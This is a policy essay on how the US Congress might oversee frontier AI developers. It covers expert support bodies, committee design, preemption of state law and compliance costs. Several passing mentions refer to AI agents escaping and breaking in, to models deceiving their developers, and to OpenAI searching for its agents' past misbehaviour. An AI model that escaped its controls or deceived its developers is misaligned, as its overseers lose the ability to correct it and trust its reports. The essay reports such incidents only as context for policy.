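In September 2026 the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the companies to write rules for AI development. Common Dreams' *'We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike'* quotes him as wanting a partnership with industry. The companies do know more, but a company's engineers have a strong interest in how legislators interpret its logs, so Congress needs some experts of its own.

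Congress used to have more help in understanding technical evidence. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment, under a board of six senators and six representatives split evenly between the parties. The office set out what was known, what was uncertain and what the options were, without telling members how to vote. It took advice from outside panels that usually included people who disagreed. In 1983, for example, it reviewed the research on lie detectors and found little evidence that they worked for screening employees. Five years later Congress barred most private employers from using them that way. A similar review of the tests that developers use to decide whether a model is safe would be very useful now.

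A new Republican majority defunded the office in 1995. It wanted to shrink Congress's own budget, and the office cost about $22 million a year. Critics also said that the office duplicated other bodies, took too long and leaned to the left, a suspicion that had grown since a 1984 paper cast doubt on President Reagan's plans for missile defence. The complaint about speed is partly valid for AI. A study could take two years, and developers releasing one major model every 110 days would release six in that time.

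| Body | Approximate staff | Examples of its work | Power to get company records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office of Technology Assessment (closed) | 140 | About 750 studies in all | Its board could issue subpoenas |
| Government Accountability Office | 3,500, with over 100 in its science and technology team | Reports on how companies train generative AI (2024) and on its environmental and human effects (2025) | Limited, unless a law or contract gives access |
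| Congressional Research Service | 600 | A comparison of American and foreign approaches to regulating AI (2025) | None of its own |
| UK Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology | 20, plus visiting doctoral students | Briefings on AI policy (2024) and AI in mental healthcare (2025) | None |

The Government Accountability Office is the closest thing Congress has to a replacement. It set up its science and technology team in 2019 and is good at long, careful work on federal programmes, but it has weak access to companies. In 2025 it reported that developers generally weren't disclosing how much energy and water their models used, and it couldn't make them do so. Unless Congress gives the office a right to developers' records, a committee that wants its help will have to obtain the records first.

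The Congressional Research Service is faster. Its analysts answer members' questions in confidence, sometimes within hours, and can explain a statute or summarise the research on a type of test, but they don't run experiments on models. Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology writes short, well-reviewed briefings that prepare MPs and peers well for a hearing, but the office is too small to examine a developer's logs.

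Committees also borrow experts. Axios' *Democratic AI staffers to watch* (2023) describes Courtney Gibbons, a mathematician on a fellowship from a scientific society, who was helping the Senate's Homeland Security Committee research and draft AI legislation. It also reports that a Commerce Committee staffer who had helped negotiate the CHIPS and Science Act was leaving for a government agency, with no replacement yet. Fellowships are a cheap way to get expertise, but a fellow usually leaves around the time their experience would start to speed up a new investigation.

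Nat Purser, of a research institute that favours compulsory audits, told AP that as models grow more powerful, "It's getting harder to understand why they're doing what they're doing". A committee that plans to investigate developers regularly should probably keep three or four permanent technical staff to write precise requests and spot evasive answers the same day. They could send bigger questions to the Government Accountability Office or an outside examiner. Reviving the Office of Technology Assessment would also be worthwhile and fairly simple, because Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created it and would only have to fund the office.

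### Existing committees, a select committee or a joint one

Existing committees have the strongest powers because they can write bills as well as issue subpoenas. They also have continuity, since House Democrats consider length of service on a committee when choosing its chair (The Rio Times, 2026, *US Democrats’ Committee Chairs Take Shape*). But AI falls under many committees. When Senator Ben Ray Luján asked for a Senate select committee in September, he listed national security, biotechnology, energy, communications, financial markets and employment among the areas involved. *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI* (Keith, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "does not fit neatly within a single policy lane". A developer could have to explain the same incident to five committees, none of which had seen all the evidence.

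A House select committee could collect that evidence in one place. The House can create one by its own vote and decide whether to give it subpoena power. But most select committees can't send bills to the floor. The House committee on competition with China, for example, investigates and tries to persuade other committees to legislate. A select committee on AI would also expire in January 2029 unless the next House renewed it.

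A joint committee has members from both chambers, so a developer would face one set of questions and one set of rules for protecting its files. Congress could create it by concurrent resolution, which doesn't need the president's signature. But bargaining between the two chambers would take longer, and if the committee couldn't write bills, its members would still depend on the chairs of existing committees.

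The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which lasted from 1946 to 1977, had what advocates of a single AI committee want. By law, the Atomic Energy Commission had to keep it "fully and currently informed" about a programme so secret that most members of Congress knew very little about it. Unusually for a joint committee, it could also write legislation. Members stayed long enough to learn the subject. Representative Chet Holifield, for example, served from the beginning until he retired in 1974. In 1957 he led public hearings on radioactive fallout from bomb tests, which gave Americans a much fuller account of the danger than they had before.

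The same committee badly wanted nuclear power to succeed and pressed the commission to build reactors faster. In 1957 two of its members, Melvin Price and Clinton Anderson, sponsored the law that capped the industry's liability for a single accident at $560 million, most of which the government would pay. There was a reasonable case for the cap, because companies wouldn't build reactors without it. But the members responsible for checking that reactors were safe had now staked their careers on building them, and they had almost no rivals in Congress to question their judgement. By the 1970s critics of nuclear power saw the committee as part of the industry. The House took away its power over bills in January 1977, and Congress abolished it later that year.

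The intelligence committees, which the Senate set up in 1976 and the House in 1977, have had similar benefits and a milder version of the same problem. Agencies must keep them informed, and their cleared staff can follow a subject for years. The CIA investigation would have been impossible without that access. But both committees knew that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and most of their members defended the programme until it became public. People who spend years on secret work tend to adopt its assumptions, and their colleagues can't easily correct them.

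An AI committee would be better without exclusive jurisdiction over AI. It could hold the sensitive records and employ the specialists, while existing committees kept their power to write bills and call the same companies to testify. Congress has a similar arrangement for taxes. The Joint Committee on Taxation employs economists and lawyers who advise both chambers, and its staff can see confidential tax returns, but other committees write the tax bills.

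### What the incoming leaders want

Senator Chris Van Hollen proposed roughly that division of labour. IBTimes UK's *AI Regulation Emerges as Key Issue in Chris Van Hollen's Bid* reports that he wanted a bipartisan joint committee to complement the existing ones without taking over their legislative work. He lost the Democratic leadership election to Chuck Schumer on 1 December, and Schumer hasn't said where he stands. Senator John Hickenlooper, who had pressed both candidates for a plan, prefers a select committee in the Senate alone. By 4 December senators had not decided whether to create one.

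Hakeem Jeffries, the next Speaker, declined in October to rule out a House select panel. His plans were still unclear on 9 November, according to Reuters' *US House Democratic leader says lawmakers need answers on Nvidia*. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming chairs were lobbying against the panel later that month to protect their own jurisdictions.

Senators who run or expect to run committees have been publicly cautious about a proposed select committee on AI. Ron Wyden, the incoming chair of Finance, said he would "want to see the specifics". Bernie Sanders, who expects to chair the health and labour committee, didn't immediately endorse the idea. Ted Cruz, the outgoing Republican chair of Commerce, said that taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense", as WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* reports. Chairs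 have an obvious interest in protecting their committees' authority, but they could also be right that a new committee would spend its first months hiring staff and negotiating rules, while the existing ones could start on 3 January.

Jeffries already has a party commission on AI, which he launched in December 2025 to work with "the innovation community" and the relevant committees, according to Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation* (2025). It has no Republicans and no subpoena power. Truthout's *Democrats Backed by Industry Super PACs Are Writing the Party’s AI Plan*, an investigation republished from The Lever, found that the commission's five members had received outsized support from AI investors, executives and political groups. One such group, Leading the Future, endorsed Representative Josh Gottheimer in a year when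 he had no primary opponent. It also spent more than $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act.

The donations don't prove that anyone changed a position. Gottheimer later sponsored the bill for National Security Agency reviews of new models, which an industry group would be unlikely to seek. But the atomic energy committee became close to its industry with far less campaign money, so Jeffries should be careful about whom he appoints to a panel that would see developers' secrets.

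### The AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

While the leaders argued about committees, Democrats George Whitesides and Don Beyer and Republican Nathaniel Moran launched the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House on 19 November 2026. The caucus has no formal investigative powers, so it needs no one's permission to investigate informally. Seven of its 26 founding members were Republicans (Smalley, 2026, *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*).

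According to Rep. George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026), the caucus will back bills, publicise the risks of AI, connect offices with outside experts and give members who sit on none of the relevant committees a way to contribute. When a serious incident happens, it will bring in developers, technical experts and officials to brief members and staff. Lau and colleagues add that the caucus hopes to use its members' contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies to work out what caused an incident.

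The first House letter to OpenAI went out 15 days after Hugging Face announced its break-in. A caucus with the right contacts could have arranged a briefing within a few days. But a caucus can't compel anyone to attend. House rules also don't let it employ its own staff, so members' aides would have to organise the briefings and judge what they heard while the developer was still investigating.

The caucus will be more useful if its members pass the unanswered questions to a committee that can demand records. Some members are well placed to do this. Greg Casar and Doris Matsui led the August letter to OpenAI, and Zoe Lofgren is poised to chair the House science committee. AI is one of her three legislative priorities there, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’*.

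## Does a clear oversight law give developers legal certainty?

A clear reporting law gives developers some certainty because they can look up what to file, with whom and by when. It does less to settle what a vague standard means, and it can't stop a later legislature from changing the rules. Regulatory certainty is a company's ability to predict which rules apply to it, what they mean, who enforces them and how long they will last, whether or not it likes the rules.

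### A statute compared with an investigation

California's SB 53 answers most of these questions quite well. A developer can count its computing operations and revenue, so it can usually tell before training a model whether the law will apply. It also knows that it has 15 days to report most incidents and that the attorney general brings any case. The law's weakness is vague wording, such as the test of "materially increased" risk for a model that deceives its developer.

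A company under investigation can predict much less. OpenAI could hardly have known years ago that Senator Josh Hawley would want a list of its agents' escapes and break-ins going back to the company's founding. It also couldn't tell whether a subpoena would follow, or whether the inquiry would continue after the election if Hawley stopped being chairman.

Under a reporting statute, a developer that files everything on time can still receive a subpoena, and investigators may well draw their questions from its filings. The statute would probably make such demands less disruptive, because a company that already counts its violations every quarter can answer a letter about them fairly quickly. Some oversight also makes the law clearer. If a committee got California's Office of Emergency Services to say publicly which kinds of deception it expects developers to report, every developer could use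 the answer.

The federal FRONTIER Act would define its terms more fully than SB 53 does. According to a July summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the Act would give the new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks and define which changes to a model count as substantial. SB 53 has no such minimum. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) points out that xAI complies with the California law by publishing a bare framework in general terms. A federal minimum would take away xAI's freedom to do this, but it would show every developer what an adequate framework looks like.

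The bill also limits overlapping lawsuits. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, would let state attorneys general who opt in sue very large developers over the independent assessments it requires. They would normally have to notify the US Attorney General first, and they couldn't start a case over a violation that the Attorney General was already pursuing. A developer would not have to fight the federal government and a state over the same failure at the same time, though it might still have to fight several states at once.

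### When it pays to wait

Uncertainty can make a company delay a project that looks profitable. Suppose a project costs a developer 100, which it can't recover, and immediately returns 150 under a light rule or 80 under a strict one. The two rules are equally likely.

Investing now returns 115 on average, a gain of 15. If the company waits a year, it learns the rule and invests only if the rule is light. It then has an even chance of gaining 50 or nothing, which averages 25. At a discount rate of 10%, a gain of 25 next year is worth about 22.7 today, which is more than 15, so the company should wait.

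| Situation | Value of investing now | Value of waiting a year | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown rule, light or strict | 15 | 22.7 | Wait |
| Known middling rule, returning 115 | 15 | 13.6 | Invest now |
| Known strict rule, returning 80 | −20 | 0 | Drop the project |
| Unknown rule, and a rival takes half the gain from waiting | 15 | 11.4 | Invest now |

A known middling rule gets the company to invest at once, because it has nothing to learn by waiting. But the company would have preferred the uncertainty, because the chance to wait and see was worth 22.7 to it and the middling rule is worth only 15.

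The result changes again when a rival is close behind. If the company would lose more than about a third of its gain by waiting a year, it does better to invest now, without knowing the rule. A clear law could then reduce investment, since a company that knew the rule today would go ahead only if the rule was light. The company would still be better off, with an average gain of 25 instead of 15, because it would avoid bad investments. The claim that certainty increases investment is therefore independent of the claim that it helps companies.

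The example includes only the company's money. If the project would also cause 60 in damage to other people under the light rule, it would destroy more value than it created, and stopping it would be right. The numbers are invented, so they show how uncertainty could delay a project but not how often it does.

Frontier AI development in 2026 looks like a race. Technology companies invested very heavily in data centres and new models during a year when the rules kept changing, so legal uncertainty probably wasn't holding the leading developers back much. They might have invested even more under settled rules. Some of the spending was also less risky than it looks, because a company can rent out a data centre if its own plans fail, though it can't recover the cost of a training run. Uncertainty may matter more to a hospital that is considering buying an AI system and can wait a year without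 losing much to a competitor.

### Evidence from other industries

Economists have tested whether uncertainty delays investment, though the main studies aren't about AI companies. In their 2016 paper *Measuring Economic Policy Uncertainty*, Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built the best-known index of policy uncertainty. They counted articles in ten large American newspapers that mentioned the economy, uncertainty and a policy term such as "regulation" or "Congress". When the index rose, firms in industries that depended more on government spending invested less and had more volatile share prices.

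They estimated that, for the American economy as a whole, a rise as large as the one between 2005–06 and 2011–12 would precede a fall of about 6% in investment. This figure is weaker evidence than the comparison between firms, because a bad economy can both worry journalists and cut investment.

Huseyin Gulen and Mihai Ion applied the same index to listed American companies in *Policy Uncertainty and Corporate Investment*, also from 2016. A doubling of the index was associated with a fall of roughly 9% in the average company's investment rate. The fall was larger for companies whose investments were harder to reverse, as the waiting example predicts. Gulen and Ion also removed the part of the American index that moved with Canada's, to strip out economic shocks common to both countries, and still found the effect.

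These are decent reasons to think that policy uncertainty delays some investment. They are weak evidence about reporting duties for AI developers, because the index combines taxes, public spending, interest rates and much else, and most of the companies studied probably weren't in a race like the one between OpenAI and Anthropic.

Ariel Dora Stern's 2017 study, *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, is more relevant because it concerns what a single regulator wants. She found that the US Food and Drug Administration took 34% longer, or 7.2 more months, to approve the first high-risk medical device of a new type than to approve later ones. She roughly estimates that a delay of that length accounts for at least 7% of the total cost of bringing such a device to market.

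Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was, and that they fell once the agency published objective guidelines. This is good evidence that writing down what a regulator expects can save companies time and money. However, the evidence comes from a licensing system, and a developer that only has to file reports doesn't have to wait for approval.

The agency could also write guidelines because it knew how to test the devices. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the most important requirements of a proposed federal framework, including severe-risk evaluations and outside audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. A regulator that published detailed AI standards now would probably have to rewrite them fairly soon, so any clarity they gave developers about the rules would be temporary.

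In September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation that can evolve as the technology does", according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). This request has the same problem, because evolving rules are harder to plan around than fixed ones. Congress could reduce the conflict between flexibility and certainty by fixing the duties and the enforcer in the statute and letting an agency revise the tests on a published schedule.

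### Federal review without published rules

Developers have had good reason to want a statute since June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. The relevant section of the order stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock explains that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public entirely.

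The government next asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which went to only a small group of partners on 26 June. By 8 July the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to an Axios report cited in Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it.

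The Center for American Progress, a think tank that is highly critical of the administration, calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. It worries that a president could use such reviews to favour friends and punish enemies, although it accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. Bullock also leaves open whether that action was wise. He objects that officials improvised, relied on powers not designed for AI, and gave the company no due process.

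Whatever the system is called, a developer can't tell which capabilities will lead to a restriction, how long a review will take or how to appeal. OpenAI waited less than two weeks, but it couldn't have known in advance that the delay would be so short, and the next developer might wait much longer. The Anthropic episode evidently didn't deter OpenAI from launching, as one would expect when developers are competing to release models.

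The FRONTIER Act would replace some of this improvisation with a fixed procedure. Federal officials, including the president, could lawfully restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through an emergency order under the bill. The order would have to describe the danger and the conditions for lifting the restriction. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary of Commerce would have to decide the matter within 30 days of the request and show adequate evidence for the order.

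This would still be harsh. A provisional order followed by a final one could take a model out of use for about four and a half months. The Secretary could then renew the final order any number of times, for up to 90 days each time, by making a new finding for each renewal. While the provisional order was in force, courts could review it only on constitutional grounds. But the developer would at least know how long each order could last and what the Secretary had to show to renew it, and could challenge a final order in court.

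The protection also has a large gap. It covers only restrictions based on an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines about as narrowly as SB 53 does. An official who restricted a model because foreign spies might use it to steal secrets could argue that the bill didn't apply. An action like the one against Anthropic in June could then happen again under export control law.

### How different are the states' rules?

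Developers complain most often about state laws. Representative Scott Peters, who supported the FRONTIER Act at its introduction, praised its uniform standards as an alternative to a patchwork of rules across 50 states, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Jay Obernolte's office. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, 131 of which became law, according to Broadband Breakfast.

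Those numbers greatly overstate the problem for frontier safety rules, because state AI bills also cover deepfakes, workplace surveillance, consumer protection and many other subjects. Only California, New York and Illinois have this kind of frontier law, and Bullock describes their transparency rules as substantially identical. IAPP's *A view from DC* found that a federal draft in June had a scope remarkably similar to all three. The main difference is that Illinois also requires independent audits.

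Different rules don't necessarily conflict. A conflict arises if one law requires what another forbids. A developer that reports every incident within New York's 72 hours will normally meet California's 15-day deadline too. It has to fill in another form, but it knows how to obey both laws.

Matt Schruers, who runs the trade group, gave an example that comes close. According to Keith, he complained that some online safety rules require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. He also worried that states would define AI products differently. These are fair concerns for companies that offer chatbots to the public, including the frontier developers, but they have little to do with reporting a catastrophic risk. The stronger argument for national rules is that nobody knows what the next 20 states will pass.

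In November 2025, Trump demanded "one Federal Standard" for AI (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The next month he signed Executive Order 14365. It told the Justice Department to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, made this objection within days of the order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A company still has to obey the state law while federal lawyers try to overturn it. It might spend money complying with a law that is later overturned, or ignore one that is upheld.

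Colorado's AI rules have been particularly confusing for companies. The state passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Both xAI and the Justice Department sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a milder replacement based mainly on notices. EPIC complained that the new version had lost important safety and testing requirements. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflicted. EPIC replied that the commission had no power to displace state law. Bullock thinks the federal bill then under discussion would almost certainly have displaced the milder law as well. The executive order may eventually lead to fewer state rules, but in its first year it mostly made it harder to predict which ones would last.

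### A freeze, a ceiling or a floor

Congress can override state law, which is called preemption. A federal ceiling blocks stricter state rules, while a federal floor allows them. The Senate rejected an extreme form of preemption in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The White House tried again with a legislative framework in March 2026, arguing that states shouldn't regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* notes that the framework exempted general child-protection laws.

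On 4 June, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft. The draft would have combined federal safety rules with a three-year block on state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that Trahan had already faced significant pushback over the idea.

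No earlier preemption law had used the phrase "specifically regulating", so nobody could be sure what it covered. Bullock expects that courts would have judged a state law by what it did in practice, however its drafters had described it. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), in which the Supreme Court treated California's ban on certain sales of pig meat as an indirect order to slaughterhouses that federal law didn't allow the state to give. Similarly, a state rule about what chatbots may tell children might count as regulating development if companies could realistically obey it only by retraining their models.

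Bullock's list of laws that the draft would almost certainly have displaced includes a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material. Trahan's office gave a shorter list. Besides the three frontier safety laws, it named California's law on disclosing training data and parts of the state's law on labelling AI content (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). When a sponsor and a sympathetic expert disagree about which laws a clause would displace, companies will probably need a court to decide. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states also warned that technology companies would use the clause to challenge state laws in court.

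The three-year limit was another source of uncertainty. A developer would know when the freeze was due to end, but not whether Congress would renew it or what the states would pass if it didn't. Doug Fiefia, the Utah Republican whose own AI bill failed this year, objected that such a freeze would last too long. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, arguing that states would be unable to respond to new risks.

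The FRONTIER Act, which the same sponsors introduced in July, has no time limit and restricts states more narrowly. States couldn't impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosures about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers handle it, or incident reports. They could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and enforce general laws.

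This clause is much clearer than the June wording, but parts of it could still end up in court. Trahan's office says it is aimed at laws such as SB 53, but California could argue that SB 53's duties aren't "new" because developers already have to follow them. The part on incident reports also refers to any AI model, not just a frontier model. Read literally, it would stop a state from requiring reports about smaller models, even though the federal bill wouldn't require those reports either. A judge might avoid that result by pointing to the word "frontier" in the heading.

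The bill's timing is also a problem because most of its duties would start a year after enactment, and some depend on rules that the Under Secretary still has to write. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute, which generally liked the bill, asked Congress not to displace state laws until their federal replacements were ready. Otherwise developers might spend a year under neither set of rules, which would leave them certain of their legal position but give the public less information.

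According to Trahan's summary of 19 November, the federal law would now set a minimum standard for state laws instead of a maximum. It would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in place. The table shows how the three versions would probably treat some state rules, assuming that the new version keeps the July exceptions and reporting deadline.

| State rule | June draft: three-year freeze | July text: ceiling | November summary: floor |
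|---|---|---|---|
| California's 15 days to report an incident | Displaced | Probably displaced | Displaced, because the federal deadline is 72 hours |
| A future state deadline of 24 hours | Displaced | Displaced | Survives |
| California's law on disclosing training data | Displaced | Probably survives | Probably survives |
| A rule on what chatbots may tell children | Unclear | Survives | Probably survives |

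A floor gives developers a minimum that applies everywhere, but not a single national rule. It also raises the question of who decides whether a state law is more protective. A 24-hour deadline is stricter than a 72-hour one, but a state might require reports within 24 hours only for incidents that injure someone. A developer would then need to know whether to compare the laws provision by provision or as a whole.

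### What each side wants

Industry groups mostly want one set of rules. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) notes that the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft. Schruers says the objective is a "harmonized national approach" rather than preemption for its own sake. His group was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in praise of the FRONTIER Act, and a federal floor, which states could exceed, would give it less of the uniformity it wants. The group also claims that preemption would bring large economic benefits, based on its own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI.

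Fiefia would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government and keep children's safety, deepfakes and fraud for the states. The July bill makes a similar division, even though it would displace most of what he proposed in Utah. His main complaint is that states acted because Congress hadn't. He also thinks states can try different approaches and give federal lawmakers examples to copy.

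Public Citizen, Public Knowledge and the labour federation AFL-CIO quickly raised concerns about the June freeze. Butler makes a more constructive proposal, which is for Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Courts could then strike down state rules only where they directly conflict with federal ones. If the federal law were strong enough, states would presumably have less reason to add to it. This seems the most promising way to get rules that are both strict and fairly uniform, but it depends on Congress updating the law often enough that states don't feel they must step in.

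Developers might also want certainty about lawsuits, which none of these versions of preemption would provide. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes letting developers opt in to oversight by private bodies that the government authorises. Developers that opted in and met a higher standard of care would get protection from tort claims (civil suits for damages) when customers misused their models. This would make developers' costs much easier to predict, but some victims of misuse might get no compensation from the developer. The FRONTIER Act would shield the verification organisations that assess developers from most lawsuits, but not the developers themselves, so a developer could pass every assessment and still lose in court.

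Congress may not settle any of this soon. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December. But Trahan may now go ahead without him, according to a Politico report relayed by Lau and colleagues. In a discussion on 1 December, Fiefia and Butler both doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers questioned how comprehensive any law would be. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) quotes Andy Jung's warning that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different laws. A developer planning a model for late 2027 should probably expect to deal with several state laws and an informal federal review, and can't count on learning the federal rules by waiting another year.

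## Does oversight slow innovation?

Reporting and audit duties cost a large AI developer very little compared with its revenue, so they probably don't slow it down much. Having to wait for permission to release a model could cost far more. Even light duties could be a serious burden for a start-up covered by a law. Nobody appears to have measured a frontier AI law's effect on innovation, so the evidence consists of cost forecasts and studies of other kinds of regulation.

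The table separates five costs that people often lump together.

| Cost | How it could slow innovation | Who bears it | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and audits | Engineers and lawyers work on filings instead of products | The developer | Accepting documents the company already publishes |
| Delayed releases | A finished model earns nothing while it waits for review | The developer and its customers | Filing at release, or a review with a fixed deadline |
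| Exposed secrets | Rivals copy a method, so inventing it pays less | Mainly the developer | Confidential filings |
| Barriers to smaller firms | A fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small budget | Start-ups and their potential customers | Thresholds, with lighter duties below them |
| Political pressure | A company changes what its model says to please an investigator | Users, and companies caught between parties | Limiting routine reports to safety |

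### Staff and audits

California officials estimated what SB 53 would cost the state but not what it would cost companies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the state's Justice Department expected to spend about $2 million a year, including on eight staff. The estimate was for a July 2025 version of the bill, which would have sent incident reports to the attorney general and required outside audits from 2030. Legislators later dropped the audits and redirected the incident reports to another office, so the estimate is out of date.

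The closest official estimate of the reporting burden on companies comes from a rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 and never finished. The proposal (Federal Register, 2024) would have required developers to file confidential quarterly reports on their training plans, security and safety tests. The department expected up to 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on these reports. For 15 companies, that is an average of 333 hours each, or about two working weeks for one person per report.

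Rinehart (2025) recounts in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* that business groups thought this was far too low. The head of a crypto payments company suggested $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each developer. Official estimates of paperwork are unreliable, but they can be too high as well as too low. When the Government Accountability Office reviewed 200 of them in 2018, it found one that understated the cost by as much as $270 million and another that overstated the time by more than 12 million hours.

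In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked several chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many hours compliance would take. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours a year after that. The bill he gave them, from June 2025, still required audits, so the figures probably overstate the work the final law requires. Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign that the law's compliance costs are unpredictable, but it may equally be a sign that chatbots are bad at making these estimates. When he tried the same method on the federal proposal, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours and Claude 1,140, and he called all such estimates "heroic".

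The most detailed estimate of compliance costs comes from The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), which looked at a European Parliament draft that was stricter than other versions then under negotiation. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, the analysis estimated €362,500 for five extra staff working for three months, about €101,000 for outside evaluation and €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was 1.34% of the investment needed to build the model. For a model a hundred times larger, the total was about €1.4 million, or only 0.07% of the investment, because most compliance costs barely grow with the size of the model.

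The Future Society favours stricter rules, so it had a reason to find low costs. It made some cautious assumptions, such as San Francisco salaries and a model that fails its first outside evaluation and needs a second. But it counted only the cost of work that developers weren't already doing, and it had no technical standards whose cost it could estimate.

The next table shows these estimates as shares of annual revenue for three hypothetical developers. One is clearly large, with revenue of $20 billion. The other two have revenue at the thresholds for extra duties, which are $500 million in California and New York and $50 million in the federal FRONTIER Act. The table uses a rate of $100 an hour for the official estimate, close to the lawyers' wage that California's economists have used, and $400 an hour for the New York estimate, about the market rate for contract engineers. It converts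 euros at $1.10. The last row shows the cost if every estimate is much too low and the company needs ten full-time people at $400,000 each.

| Estimate | Yearly cost | $20 billion revenue | $500 million | $50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal proposal, official (333 hours) | $33,300 | 0.0002% | 0.007% | 0.07% |
| Federal proposal, critic's high figure | $815,500 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 1.6% |
| New York bill, chatbots' high figure (2,810 hours) | $1.1 million | 0.006% | 0.2% | 2.2% |
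| EU draft, one very large model | $1.6 million | 0.008% | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| Ten full-time staff | $4 million | 0.02% | 0.8% | 8% |

SB 53 requires less than the June 2025 New York bill did, so 0.2% of revenue probably overestimates the cost for a company just above California's $500 million threshold. The $50 million company would have to do much less under SB 53. For each new model, it would publish a report with basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports and its intended uses. If that took 40 hours at $400 an hour, it would cost $16,000, or 0.03% of revenue. The company would also have to report critical safety incidents, if it had any.

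Revenue is a misleading measure of a start-up's compliance burden. The Future Society estimated that a model at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations requires an investment of nearly €2 billion at 2023 prices. A company with $50 million in revenue would need a great deal of investors' money to build one, and ten compliance staff would cost about 0.2% of the total investment.

Outside assessments are harder to price because the FRONTIER Act's "independent verification organizations" don't exist yet. If each assessment cost ten times what The Future Society allowed for outside evaluation of its largest model, two a year would cost about $9 million. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company at the bill's $5 billion threshold for very large developers.

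An audit will also cost more if nobody has decided what it should check, because a cautious auditor will ask to see everything. In the December 2026 discussion that Keith covered, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) sensibly suggested that lawmakers first say what an audit would measure, and that they draw on established bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

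None of these figures includes the time of the few people who understand a company's monitoring well enough to describe it. If they spent a week on every filing, the loss of their other work might cost the company more than their salaries. Still, OpenAI was spending over $500,000 a day in October 2026 searching for its agents' past misbehaviour. Eight days at that rate would cover the yearly cost of the ten compliance staff.

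### Delays and secrets

Delaying a release can easily cost a developer more than compliance paperwork. If a new model would add $50 million a month to a developer's profits, a 30-day delay would cost about twelve times as much as the ten compliance staff. A delay also shortens a model's useful life. If a major new model comes out every 110 days, a 30-day review takes up 27% of that time and a 60-day review takes up 55%.

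SB 53 causes almost no delay, because a developer can put its report in the technical document it would have published with the model anyway. The proposed National Security Agency review, limited to 30 or 60 days, would delay releases less if the agency worked alongside the developer's own testers instead of waiting for them to finish.

Some delays are justified. OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its own tests found, and an outside review that found a similar fault would presumably have been right to delay the launch. A delay is wasted when the review finds nothing, which will sometimes happen under any review process.

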